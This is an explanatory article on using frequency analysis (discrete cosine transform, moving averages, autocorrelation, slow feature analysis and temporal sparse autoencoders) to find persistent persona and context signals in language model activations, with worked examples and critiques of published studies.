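# Frequency analysis along token positions for detecting persona, goals and other persistent context in language models

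## Activations along a text as signals with slow and fast parts

Frequency analysis along token positions studies the numbers that a language model computes at successive words of a text. It treats these numbers as a signal, like the voltage on a microphone cable, and splits the signal into slow-changing and fast-changing parts.

If a user asks a chatbot to play a pirate, the persona may last for thousands of words, and so may a goal that the model picks up early in the conversation, while grammar and word choice change at every word. The question is whether speed of change alone can separate the persona from the grammar. Most of the tools for studying this are older than language models and come from audio engineering, image compression and the study of vision.

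### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, it computes an activation, a vector of numbers. In BERT-Base, a language model from 2018, that vector has 768 entries. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream.

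Most of the arithmetic in a layer stays at one position. Only attention brings information into a position from other positions. If "you are a pirate" appears at the top of a conversation and still affects the activations at token 3,000, attention carried that information there, either directly or through positions in between. In chatbots, attention can bring information only from earlier tokens, while in BERT it can also bring it from later ones.

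A direction in activation space is a list of weights, one for each entry of the activation vector. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives one number per token, and these numbers form a signal along the text. The simplest direction picks out a single entry of the vector, called a neuron. In *Language Through a Prism*, Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) filtered the signals from BERT's neurons to separate word-level from document-level information.

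Researchers can also choose a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a labelled property, such as the topic, from activations. The weights of a linear probe are a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, where every feature has its own direction and a strength at each token. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) points out that standard SAEs encode each token separately, so they have no explicit way to represent what lasts from one token to the next. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers use steering, which means adding the direction to the activations and checking whether the output changes.

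Some researchers get persona directions from labelled examples. Frequency analysis starts with no labels at all and sorts by speed.

### One signal worked by hand

Here is a signal over eight tokens:

3, 1, 3, 1, 7, 5, 7, 5

It moves at every token, yet something larger clearly happens between the fourth and the fifth. Average the tokens in pairs and the result is 2, 2, 6, 6. Write each average twice, subtract it from the original, and the signal falls into two rows:

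| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Slow component | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fast component | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

If the pirate persona began at token 5, one would look for it in the slow row. But a change of topic at token 5 could produce exactly the same row, because the calculation separates parts of the signal by how quickly they change, not by what they represent.

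### The discrete cosine transform

Averaging in pairs worked because the example was convenient. The general tool is the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes any list of N numbers as a sum of N waves. With tokens numbered n = 0 to N−1, and x(n) for the signal at token n, the strength of wave k is

f(k) = Σ x(n) · cos[ (π/N) · (n + ½) · k ],  for k = 0, 1, …, N−1

where the sum runs over all tokens. Each coefficient f(k) measures how well the signal lines up with one cosine wave. The transform loses nothing, because the coefficients give the signal back:

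x(n) = f(0)/N + (2/N) · Σ f(k) · cos[ (π/N) · (n + ½) · k ],  summed over k = 1, …, N−1

When k is 0, the cosine equals 1 everywhere, so f(0) is the sum of the signal's values. In the example, the sum is 32, and dividing it by N = 8 gives the mean, 4. Scaling conventions differ, and the MIT lecture slides *Discrete Cosine Transform* (2025) include the division by N in the definition, so their coefficient 0 is the mean.

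The period of a wave, the number of tokens in one full cycle, follows from the formula. A cosine completes a cycle when the quantity inside it grows by 2π. Moving along by one token adds πk/N. So a cycle takes 2π ÷ (πk/N) = 2N/k tokens, and the frequency is k/(2N) cycles per token. For the eight-token signal the whole transform looks like this:

| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
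| Period in tokens | constant | 16 | 8 | 5.3 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Coefficient f(k) | 32 | −9.2 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 7.2 |

The periods that Tamkin and colleagues print are four times too short. They give coefficient 8 of a 512-token input a period of 32 tokens, but the formula gives 1,024/8 = 128. The error is clearest in their fastest band, coefficients 130 to 511, for which they list periods of 1 to 2 tokens. A cycle needs a high and a low, so with one number per token the shortest detectable cycle is 2 tokens long. The band's true range is about 8 tokens down to 2. Their filters still followed the coefficient numbers, so the mistake in the band labels does not affect the experiments.

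In the table, the large slow coefficient (−9.2) reflects the step from 2 to 6, and the large fast one (7.2) reflects the alternation. The step also contributes to the 4.8 in the middle, because building a sharp edge out of cosines takes some faster ones too. A persona that switches on between one token and the next will therefore leave traces well outside the slow end of the spectrum, however long it lasts.

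Text length limits how slow a wave can be measured. The slowest wave that is not flat has k = 1 and a period of 2N, so it completes half a cycle over the whole text, falling from one end to the other. For a 512-token text, that period is 1,024 tokens. A wave with a period of 10,000 tokens would look nearly constant or drift gently over those 512 tokens, so a researcher could hardly tell that it was part of a cycle or how long the cycle was. Coefficient 0 captures a persona that never changes during a text, along with everything else that stays constant, such as the text's language and author. To isolate the persona, a researcher needs texts that differ in persona, or one text in which the persona changes.

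The DCT suits text better than the more familiar discrete Fourier transform, which uses sines as well as cosines, because of how it treats the ends of a signal. The Fourier transform treats the signal as if it repeated forever, with the last token leading straight back into the first. MIT's slides show that a smooth ramp repeated this way jumps at every join, and the jumps add frequencies that the ramp never had. The DCT in effect appends a mirror image of the signal before repeating it, which removes the jump. This matters for text because a conversation may end on a different topic or in a different voice from the one it began with.

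### Low-pass, high-pass and band-pass filters

Once a signal is a list of wave strengths, we can filter it by setting some of the strengths to zero and transforming back. A low-pass filter zeroes everything above a chosen k and keeps the slow component. A high-pass filter keeps the fast component, and a band-pass filter keeps a middle range, such as waves with periods of 30 to 100 tokens.

Try it on the eight tokens. Keep coefficients 0 and 1, zero the rest, and the result is

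1.7, 2.1, 2.7, 3.5, 4.5, 5.3, 5.9, 6.3

The filter has removed the alternation, but it has also turned the step into a gentle slope that starts to rise long before token 5, because a sharp cut-off smears abrupt changes. Tamkin and colleagues used such cut-offs, which engineers call brick-wall filters, for simplicity, and noted that they can produce artefacts which a more gradual filter would reduce. However, a gradual filter lets through some of the unwanted frequencies.

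Plain averaging has a similar flaw, because the average of activations over a window still contains some faster variation. Strang (1999), in *The Discrete Cosine Transform*, plots the frequency response of the flat wave on a block of eight, which is equivalent to averaging over eight neighbours. Outside the slow range, the response rises to a second peak 13 decibels below the main one, or a bit over a fifth of its height. Longer blocks do not improve on that.

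### Filters that can run live

The filtered signal is 3.5 at token 4, although the slow component is still 2 there and doesn't change until token 5. This happens because every DCT coefficient is a sum over the whole text, including later tokens. A probe that does well on filtered activations at token 4 may therefore be using information from token 400. This is fine for studying a finished transcript, as long as one keeps it in mind, but such a filter can't be used to monitor a model while it writes, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

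A filter that runs live can draw on the present and the past only. The most common one is the exponential moving average:

h(t) = λ · h(t−1) + (1 − λ) · a(t)

Here a(t) is the incoming signal at token t, h(t) is the smoothed signal, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the fraction of the old smoothed value kept at each step. Expanding the formula gives the current token a weight of 1 − λ, the token before it (1 − λ)λ, the one before that (1 − λ)λ², and so on. Each step back multiplies the weight by λ, so the weight of a past value halves every ln(½)/ln(λ) tokens. This number of tokens is the average's half-life.

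| λ | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 693 |

This is a low-pass filter with a gradual cutoff. At λ = 0.99, a wave with a period of 625 tokens keeps about 71% of its amplitude, one with a period of 63 tokens keeps about 10%, and one with a period of 2 tokens keeps about 0.5%.

Luo and colleagues put this formula inside a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has its own λ, learned in training and capped at 0.999 to keep the timescale finite. They start h at zero and update it only forward through the text. The running average suits a monitor because it needs only one stored number per feature and no later tokens.

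The running average lags behind changes in the signal. With λ = 0.5 and a start from zero, the eight-token signal becomes 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 1.6, 4.3, 4.6, 5.8, 5.4. Some of the alternation remains, and even with this very short half-life the average doesn't come near the new level of 6 until token 7. A longer half-life smooths more but reacts more slowly. Starting from zero also makes the early averages too low. If a feature is fully on from the first token and λ is 0.999, the average reaches only 23% of the true level after 256 tokens, the length of the sequences on which Luo and colleagues trained. Measuring slow features therefore requires long texts, whether one uses cosines or a running average.

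### Autocorrelation

Speed can also be measured without any waves. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a signal with a shifted copy of itself, and the size of the shift is the lag. The National Weather Service illustrates it with a year of daily weather: for a lag of one day, line up the values for 1 January to 30 December with those for 2 January to 31 December and correlate the two lists. For lag k the usual formula, which IEEE, the engineers' professional body, also gives, divides the autocovariance at that lag by the variance:

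r(k) = Σ (x(t) − m)(x(t+k) − m) ÷ Σ (x(t) − m)²

with m for the mean. A signal that keeps its value for a long time has an r(k) that sinks slowly as k grows. One with no memory drops to about zero at lag 1. The timescale of a signal is the number of tokens it takes for r(k) to fall below some threshold, and different researchers choose different thresholds.

In the worked example, the autocorrelation of the slow row alone falls from 0.63 at lag 1 to 0.25 at lag 2. The alternation alone gives −0.88 at lag 1, because shifting it by one token reverses every sign, and +0.75 at lag 2. The full signal gives 0.23 at lag 1 and 0.35 at lag 2, and this rise reveals the alternation.

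The power spectrum of a signal lists the squared strength of each frequency in it. By the Wiener–Khinchin theorem, the power spectrum of a stationary process, one whose statistics stay the same throughout, is the Fourier transform of its autocorrelation, so each can be computed from the other. Papers that report timescales and papers that report frequency bands therefore measure the same property in different notations, at least to the extent that the text behaves as stationary. Real conversations are often not stationary, and both measures then average over stretches that may have little in common.

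Strang recounts that the inventors of the DCT in 1974 were looking for waves suited to signals in which neighbours correlate strongly, with a correlation of ρ at distance 1, ρ² at distance 2 and ρ³ at distance 3. When ρ is near 1, the DCT's cosines are close to the best possible set for compressing such a signal.

The autocorrelation and the power spectrum don't record where in a text things happen. Reversing the example to 5, 7, 5, 7, 1, 3, 1, 3 changes neither of them, so they can't distinguish a text in which the pirate arrives from one in which he leaves. The signs of the DCT coefficients keep this information, but squaring removes it. The choice of m also matters. Subtracting each text's own mean removes a persona that stays constant throughout the text, while subtracting the mean of a whole collection of texts keeps it, along with every other constant difference between texts.

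### Slow feature analysis

Filters and autocorrelation analyse a signal that the researcher has already chosen. With 768 numbers per token, the researcher could choose from infinitely many directions, and the slow ones may be mixtures of neurons that don't show up in any single neuron. Slow feature analysis searches for these slow directions. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002) introduced it in *Slow feature analysis* as a model of how a visual system might learn to recognise an object wherever it appears.

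*Slow Feature Analysis* (Escalante-B. and Wiskott, 2012) gives the example of an animal looking at a zebra. Receptors in the animal's eye switch between black and white with every small eye movement, while the zebra remains present. A function of the receptors that changes slowly will probably have something to do with the zebra. The idea carries over rather well to language models, where the hope is that a slowly changing function of neuron activations will reflect a persona, such as a pirate. This assumes that the slow features are the ones worth knowing about, but the formatting of a web page also changes slowly.

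The method looks for an output y(t) that minimises the average squared change from one moment to the next. Left at that, the winner would be a constant, so the method adds constraints: y must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and each further output must be uncorrelated with those already found. When y is a weighted sum of the inputs, the search comes down to a short recipe:

1. Subtract the mean from the activations.
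2. Rescale and rotate them so that every direction has variance one and no two directions correlate. Without this step the search would favour directions that barely vary at all.
3. Take the difference between each token's vector and the next.
4. Find the directions in which these differences have the least variance. The best is the slowest direction, the runner-up the next slowest.

For a long signal with variance one, the average squared step equals 2 − 2r(1), where r(1) is the autocorrelation at lag 1, so the slowest direction is the one with the highest r(1). The original method first expands the input with products of its entries, which lets it find slow quantities that no weighted sum of the original entries could express.

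Unlike a low-pass filter, slow feature analysis combines different signals at the same token. Suppose the worked example had a second signal that carried only the alternation: 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1. Subtracting it from the first signal at each token gives 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, 6. The step is sharp and appears without delay, and no token's value depends on any other token. Slow feature analysis looks for combinations of this kind. It needs the order of the tokens only during fitting, and can then be applied to a single activation.

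A low-pass filter turns any signal into a slow one, even random noise, so a smooth curve from such a filter is no evidence that the model holds anything steady. *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, an introduction from the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, calls low-pass filtering "a cheap but useless way of achieving slowness". That is too harsh for language models, where a persona might show up only faintly at each token and need averaging to become visible.

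One result suggests that the method can find a hidden cause. Escalante-B. and Wiskott describe an erratic-looking series of numbers in which each value follows from the previous one by a rule that slowly shifts with a hidden parameter. They fed the method ten successive values at a time, expanded with polynomials of degree 3. Although the method was not given the hidden parameter, its slowest output correlated with it at 0.96. A persona that governs word choice would be a similar hidden parameter. However, the toy series had only one slowly changing quantity, while a conversation has many.

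The method can also return a slow signal that has nothing to do with the text. Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, derived the slowest possible signals on a finite stretch when no input restricts them. They are cosines with half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half, and so on, which are the waves of the DCT. Strang's analysis contains the discrete counterpart, since his cosine vectors are the eigenvectors of a matrix that measures squared differences between neighboring values, with eigenvalues 2 − 2cos(πk/N) that grow with k. With enough freedom, the method will therefore return half a cosine whatever the text is about. BERT allows that freedom on any single text because it takes in at most 512 tokens and has 768 numbers at each, and with more weights than tokens one can generally find a direction that traces any curve. A slow direction deserves attention only if the researcher fitted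 it on many texts and it stays slow on new ones.

The same method can also work with labels. It then compares each sample with all the others that carry the same label, rather than with the next in time, and minimises the differences. Escalante-B. and Wiskott note that the linear version then becomes equivalent to Fisher discriminant analysis, a classical way of finding directions that separate labelled groups. A researcher can therefore use the same calculation to look for a persona by its slowness or by its labels. Using labels changes the assumption about which tokens belong together, from neighbours in the text to tokens that a person has marked as the same character speaking.

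## What fixed frequency filters separate in a model's activations

The argument that timescale separates context from word-level processing began in 2020 with BERT. Tamkin and colleagues split its activations into five frequency bands without using any labels, then used labelled text to test what each band was useful for. BERT is a poor stand-in for a chatbot because it learned by filling in hidden words, reads text in both directions at once, and never holds a conversation in which it could take on a persona or a goal.

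### Five bands and three tasks

Every text gives 768 signals, one per neuron. Tamkin and colleagues passed each signal through five band-pass filters, producing five filtered copies of the activations. They trained a linear probe on each copy to predict a label from the vector at a single token, keeping BERT frozen.

They picked three tasks whose labels change at different speeds. The Penn Treebank labels every word with its part of speech. The Switchboard corpus of telephone conversations labels each utterance by what it does, such as apologising, hedging or showing appreciation. The 20 Newsgroups collection labels each document only with the newsgroup it came from, such as sci.space or rec.autos.

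| Task | When the label changes | Best band | Compared with unfiltered activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | at almost every word | fastest | worse |
| Dialogue act | from utterance to utterance | middle | about the same |
| Newsgroup topic | never within a document | slowest | much better |

One NeurIPS reviewer of Tamkin and colleagues' paper objected that the neat match between tasks and frequency bands is partly assumed. The evidence that BERT's activations separate by timescale is that each task does best in its expected band, which supports the claim only if the tasks really operate on those timescales. The meta-review singled out this reviewer's comments for Tamkin and colleagues to consider.

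Tamkin and colleagues also present the result as a separation at the level of individual neurons. The experiment can't show that. Write the activations as a table X with one row per token and one column per neuron. A filter F mixes rows, and a change of directions R mixes columns, so

(F X) R = F (X R)

and the order makes no difference. Replace the 768 neurons with any other full set of 768 directions, and the five bands contain the same information for a linear probe. For the same reason, scoring filtered activations with a linear probe gives the same numbers as scoring each token first and then filtering the scores.

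### The bands in tokens

The periods printed for these bands are too short, as the previous section explained. The slip came from doubling where the formula halves. Coefficient 8 completes 4 cycles over 512 tokens, while Tamkin and colleagues count 16. Here are the bands with periods recomputed as 1,024/k:

| Band | Authors' example | Coefficients | Printed period | Correct period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
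| High | word | 130–511 | 1–2 | 2–8 |
| Mid-high | clause | 34–129 | 2–8 | 8–30 |
| Mid | sentence | 9–33 | 8–32 | 31–114 |
| Mid-low | paragraph | 2–8 | 32–256 | 128–512 |
| Low | document | 0–1 | 256 and above | 1,024 and constant |

The paper's appendix explains how the coefficient ranges were chosen. The method gives each band one coefficient and divides the remaining 507 among the bands in the proportions 1 : 4 : 16 : 64 : 256. After rounding, the bands get 2, 7, 25, 96 and 382 coefficients, which matches the published ranges exactly.

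The linguistic examples don't match the corrected periods well. The "word" band includes waves eight tokens long, enough for a whole phrase. The filter that works best for dialogue acts keeps waves of 31 to 114 tokens, which span several short sentences rather than one. These figures apply to a full 512-token input. In a shorter text, the same coefficient corresponds to a shorter wave.

### The prism layer

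Tamkin and colleagues then built the filters into the model. Their prism layer sits after BERT's last layer, divides the neurons into five groups of about 154, and passes each group through a different band filter. So this experiment, unlike the first, depends on which neurons are in which group. They trained the modified BERT for 50,000 more steps on filling in hidden words, so that it could move information into suitable groups. They gave an ordinary BERT the same extra training for comparison.

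| Probe accuracy | BERT | BERT with prism layer |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Dialogue act | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Part of speech | 95.9% | 94.4% |

The groups specialised. The slowest group alone reached 45.1% accuracy on topic and 16.8% on part of speech, while the fastest alone reached 5.3% and 84.1%. With twenty newsgroups to choose from, 5.3% is close to chance. Adding a prism layer after every layer of BERT worked less well than adding one at the end (45.2% on topic). The authors suggest that the filtering may have reduced the model's capacity.

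They also hid a hundred consecutive tokens in the middle of a text and asked both models to fill the gap. The model with the prism layer gave the correct words a higher probability, so it made more use of distant context. This is not very surprising, because a slow filter moves information between tokens, and the filtered vector at a hidden position already contains an average of the vectors at visible positions. Another reviewer noticed that the prism model did worse than ordinary BERT outside the gap.

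### How much of this is averaging?

Look at what the slowest band leaves behind. With only coefficients 0 and 1, the filtered signal at token n is

mean + (2/N) · f(1) · cos[ (π/N) · (n + ½) ]

which is the document's average plus a gentle tilt from one end to the other. Every token gets nearly the same vector. Skeptric's *Language Through Prism* (2020), a blog post from the same year, already pointed out that a frequency-zero vector is just the average, repeated at every word.

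Averaging over tokens should make topic much easier to detect, whether or not the model holds a steady representation of it. The probe predicts the newsgroup from one token at a time, and many tokens are words like "the". Suppose the topic shifts the probe's score by 0.2, while the individual word adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The shift is hard to detect from a single token, but averaging 400 tokens with independent noise reduces the standard deviation to 1/√400 = 0.05, a quarter of the shift. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring tokens are not independent. Averaging would help in the same way with static word vectors, which carry no information about context.

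The accuracies look low because Tamkin and colleagues scored a separate guess from every token, while published systems classify whole documents. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that published systems reach 86.8% on 20 Newsgroups, against 51.0% for the prism model.

The probes' failures also follow almost automatically from the filters. Removing coefficient 0 makes each neuron average to zero over the text, so a linear probe's average score for each newsgroup is the same for every document, and the probe is unlikely to do much better than chance. A probe that is given nearly the same vector at every word of a sentence can do little more than predict a common part-of-speech tag.

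*Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) reran the two extreme tasks on BERT. Topic accuracy rose from 41.3% unfiltered to 71.2% with the slowest band. A probe that learned its own filter, with a weight between 0 and 1 for every coefficient, reached 72.1%. So the average and the tilt gave almost the whole gain, without retraining BERT. The gain of about 30 points is larger than the prism layer's 19, but the comparison is rough because the two papers' unfiltered scores differ.

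The learned filter for part of speech reached 95.9%, 5.2 points above the best fixed band, by keeping some slow components along with the fast ones. Although part of speech is the most local of these tasks, it does not depend only on the fast components, because some words can be identified as nouns or verbs only from their context.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues then learned filters for seven tasks in six languages. The filters for topic, sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another were all slow, which the researchers say explains why averaging a text's vectors works for such tasks. The filters for topic and sentiment overlapped almost perfectly, so a frequency profile could hardly distinguish these two different properties. A persona that stays constant through a text would presumably have the same profile, which would make it hard to find by its frequency.

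Dialogue acts are the best check in the original experiment because the label changes within the text, so one average for the whole document can't help. On this task, the best band only matched the unfiltered activations. The prism layer added 7 points, but this involved retraining, and smoothing over an utterance is also averaging. A fairer test for topic would compare the slowest band with a probe on the plain document average. A harder test would use documents whose topic changes halfway.

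### Filtering when the classifier already pools

If averaging explains the gain, it should disappear when the classifier already uses the whole text. Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026) come close to testing this in *The Hidden States Cookbook*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, to identify a customer's intent from a short query. The intent stays the same throughout the query, as a topic does throughout a document. In half of their set-ups, a low-pass filter first kept the lowest 40% of frequencies in the last layer's activations. The classifier then combined the tokens in one of four ways: the mean, each neuron's maximum, the last token only, or a weighted average with learned weights (attention pooling).

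They used two public sets of queries, BANKING77 and CLINC150, each in a clean version and a noisy version padded with greetings and small talk. The scores are F1, an accuracy measure out of 100, averaged over ten runs. Each cell shows the score without the filter, then with it.

| Pooling | BANKING77, clean | BANKING77, noisy | CLINC150, clean | CLINC150, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 88.65 → 82.17 | 86.43 → 86.38 | 83.11 → 83.25 | 83.66 → 83.82 |
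| Maximum | 89.63 → 89.07 | 88.89 → 88.37 | 88.26 → 86.84 | 88.88 → 87.75 |
| Last token | 90.79 → 90.42 | 89.97 → 89.33 | 89.56 → 86.95 | 88.78 → 87.69 |
| Attention | 90.74 → 84.49 | 90.31 → 90.19 | 88.81 → 86.79 | 89.25 → 88.32 |

The filter helped in 2 of 16 comparisons, by less than 0.2 points each time. It didn't help with greetings and small talk either, though one might expect a slow filter to remove that sort of passing noise.

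A low-pass filter leaves the mean unchanged, so mean pooling gives the same vector with or without the filter, apart from any effect of padding. Bogachov and colleagues attribute the losses on clean queries to useful fast components that the filter removed, but this can't explain a loss under mean pooling. Three of the four mean-pooling results barely change, as expected. The fourth drops by 6.5 points, which must have another cause, and this casts doubt on their explanation for the similar drop with attention pooling on the same data. Their explanation seems more plausible for the smaller losses elsewhere. Customer queries are also very short, so the study provides little evidence about states that last for thousands of tokens.

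### Low-frequency energy in keys and values

Another line of work uses no labels and measures how energy is distributed across frequencies. In *FreqKV*, Kai, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to save memory in Llama-2-7B, a model that reads from left to right as chatbots do. Attention compares the current token with a key vector at each earlier position, then adds up the value vectors from those positions, weighted by how well the keys match. The model has to store all these keys and values. Kai and colleagues treated them as signals along the text, applied the DCT, and discarded the higher-frequency half.

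They justified this with the power spectra of keys and values over 1,000 news articles. In the first layer, the energy was not strongly concentrated in the slow components, but it shifted increasingly towards them in later layers. They concluded that the slow components hold most of the essential information, and they state in their appendix that components with higher energy are more informative.

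A component with high energy does not necessarily carry information about a persona. For example, adding 100 to every value of the eight-token signal from the previous section raises coefficient 0 from 32 to 832 and increases its energy 676-fold, but adds no information about the text. Any offset that all texts share also changes the energy without adding information, and so does a drift that depends only on position. Energy measures how large a component is. To carry information about a persona, a component has to differ between personas, and a small component can do so even when a large one does not.

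Some of Kai and colleagues' own results also indicate that the low-energy part carries information. On a collection of mathematical papers, with both methods trained and tested at a length of 32,768 tokens, their compressed model had a perplexity of 2.72, against 2.50 for a rival that kept everything. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) They explain that changing a single symbol in a formula can change its meaning, and that compression easily loses such local detail.

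They also ran two direct tests of what each half contains. In the first, they replaced 1% of the words in 100 articles with synonyms and found that the slow half of the keys and values changed less than the fast half. They take this as a sign that slow components encode global information. But a change at one token spreads its energy over all frequencies, and it changes the direction of a large vector less than that of a small one. The slow half would therefore look more stable because it has more energy. If a synonym takes up more tokens than the original word, it also shifts all the text after it, which disturbs fast components far more than slow ones.

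The second test is better, because it looks at what the model can do. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B summarise long documents with only one half of the components available:

| Summarisation score | Fast half kept | Slow half kept |
|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| Meeting transcripts | 16.5 | 21.8 |
| News articles | 15.6 | 26.9 |

The slow half clearly matters more for summaries, but "slow" here means any period above about 4 tokens. That range covers four of Tamkin and colleagues' five bands and part of the fifth, so it includes clauses and most phrases as well as the document's topic.

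Keeping only the slowest 1% of the coefficients, with periods of roughly 200 tokens or more, comes closer to the timescale of a persona. Llama-2's score on government reports then fell to 16.0, not far above its score with only the fast half. The score of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, barely fell, from 30.0 with the slow half to 29.1 with the slowest 1%. It's hard to generalize from two models whose results differ this much.

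Whether a key counts as slow also depends on where one measures it. Llama marks position by rotating pairs of entries in each key by an angle that grows with each token. Kai and colleagues took their main measurements before this rotation and found a different spectrum after it. The rotation turns a constant contribution into a wave, with a period of about 6 tokens in the fastest-turning pair, so an unchanging persona signal could appear fast when measured afterwards.

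*Towards Compressive and Scalable Recurrent Memory* (Song, Kai and colleagues, 2026) cites the energy finding as evidence that deep representations are smooth, and uses it to justify a memory that stores a text's history as a sum of polynomials. The paper describes the result as keeping "the salient semantic structure while discarding high-frequency noise". But raising the number of polynomials from 540 to 8,640, which preserves finer detail, improved perplexity on mathematical papers from 2.92 to 2.75, so at least some of the discarded detail was helping to predict the text.

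### Slow swings in the size of an activation

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) used low-frequency power to study something closer to persona. Dadfar asked Qwen 2.5-32B, an open chat model, to write 1,000 numbered observations about what happens inside it when it processes the question "what are you?", and to invent words for whatever it found. At each generated token, Dadfar recorded the norm, or length, of the activation vector at layer 8. This gives one signal per run, and its low-frequency power measures how strongly the norm varies over long stretches of text.

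Across 50 runs, this power correlated with how often the model used words like "mirror" and "reflect" (r = 0.62) and words like "expand" and "widen" (r = 0.58). Dadfar concludes that the model's descriptions of itself track its internal state.

Run length could produce these correlations, since a longer run contains more of every word and more total power. In a companion experiment on Llama 3.1-70B, the word "the" correlated with spectral power at 0.65, higher than any of the introspective words. Dadfar therefore divided the power by the number of tokens. A further Qwen correlation, between "resonance" and power at middle frequencies, then fell from 0.45 to −0.04, but the two for "mirror" and "expand" remained at 0.60 and 0.59. Those two also disappeared when the model wrote about lakes, balloons and growing cities, using the same words at least as often, but these comparisons had only 25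 runs per word group, too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably.

So something other than length probably links the words to the power, but it need not be introspection. A text with a thousand numbered entries has a rhythm, and activations that react to each new entry would produce power at the matching frequency. Runs with different rhythms may also use different vocabulary, which could account for the link. Every correlation is between whole runs, so none shows that the power rises at the point where the model writes "mirror". Dadfar describes a test within single runs as stronger and still to be done.

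The norm also discards direction, which is a drawback for finding a persona. If a pirate persona and a lawyer persona produced activations with the same norm at each token but different directions, their signals would be identical at every frequency.

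## Learned methods that split slow features from fast ones

The fixed filters in the previous section treat every neuron alike, and the researcher chooses the cutoff between slow and fast in advance. Since November 2025, three groups have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that learn this division from data. People can often tell what an SAE feature responds to, so if the approach works, it produces a list of slow features that researchers can interpret, whereas a filter only smooths the neuron activations.

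### Persistence in ordinary features

All three methods push features to be slow, so it helps to know whether features persist when nothing in their training asks them to. Luo and colleagues measured this before building their own method. They trained standard SAEs on activations from two small open models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The text came from the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. For each feature, they took the tokens at which it fired and measured how far the activation still pointed in that feature's direction τ tokens later:

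R(τ) = (mean projection τ tokens after firing − overall mean) ÷ (mean projection at firing − overall mean)

An R of 1 means the signal has kept its full strength, and an R of 0 means it has returned to its usual level.

The control text strings together whole sentences, each from a different document from the one before. R fell roughly as τ^−0.32 in real documents and roughly as τ^−0.9 in the shuffled text. On those curves, R at a lag of 64 tokens is 26% of its lag-1 value in real documents and 2% in the shuffled text.

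The model processed each shuffled text as one sequence, so attention could have carried the subject of one sentence into the next, but the signal still faded. Most of the persistence therefore seems to come from the text, because a document about tax law keeps supplying words that activate tax-law features. Shuffling also changes subject, author, style and source at once, so the control doesn't show which of them persists.

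Luo and colleagues also tested whether a standard SAE loses information by reconstructing each token without using earlier ones. They added weighted features from an earlier token to the SAE's reconstruction of the current one. On Pythia this removed at most 0.9% of the remaining error at a lag of one token and 0.2% at a lag of 32. On Gemma the gain was about 0.4% at lag 1 and almost zero by lag 16. Features from unrelated documents gave no gain, so the small effect is real. The current activation already contains nearly everything that the earlier features could add.

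In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied whole activations instead of features. They found that up to 80% of an activation's variance lies in the space spanned by the 500 activations before it. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, since 500 random vectors would span 22% of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space. The autocorrelation also changed with position in the text, and the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew along the text. Activations are therefore not stationary, and no single spectrum or timescale describes a whole text.

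### Temporal SAEs

Many features in standard SAEs represent single words. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of features for the word "the" in one public SAE. The paper's alternative, the Temporal SAE, reserves 20% of its roughly 16,000 features for "high-level" information and the rest for details of the current token.

Two parts of the training objective concern reconstruction. The high-level features alone must rebuild the activation as well as they can, and all the features together must rebuild it more exactly. A third part, the contrastive loss, applies only to the high-level features. For token i in a batch of N tokens from different texts it is

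loss = −log [ exp s(z(i), z′(i)) ÷ Σ exp s(z(i), z′(j)) ],  summed over j = 1, …, N

where z(i) is the list of high-level features at token i, z′(i) is the same list one token earlier, and s is cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists point in the same direction. The numerator rewards features that agree between neighbours, and the denominator punishes features that also agree with tokens from elsewhere in the batch. A second copy of the loss runs the comparison in the other direction.

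Features that never changed would agree perfectly between neighbours, but they would also agree with every other text, so the fraction would be 1/N, no better than guessing. Slow feature analysis, described in the first section, rules out constant features by requiring a variance of one, while the contrastive loss rules them out by requiring differences between texts. A high-level feature can therefore satisfy the loss by marking which document a token belongs to, whether through the document's subject, author or formatting.

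To see what the features represented, Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on them using MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. One probe predicted the subject of the question ("semantics"), another which question a token came from ("context"), and a third the token's part of speech ("syntax"). Probes on the Temporal SAE predicted subject and question clearly better than probes on two SAEs trained without the contrastive loss, and predicted part of speech as well or nearly as well. The same pattern held on Wikipedia and on other web text. The Temporal SAE's reconstructions were also nearly as accurate. On Gemma it explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for the other two.

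The two groups of features overlapped more than their names suggest. The high-level group carried most of the information about subject and question, but both groups encoded part of speech about equally well.

The researchers then changed one piece of the training at a time, on Pythia. Each cell shows how a probe limited to five features changed in accuracy:

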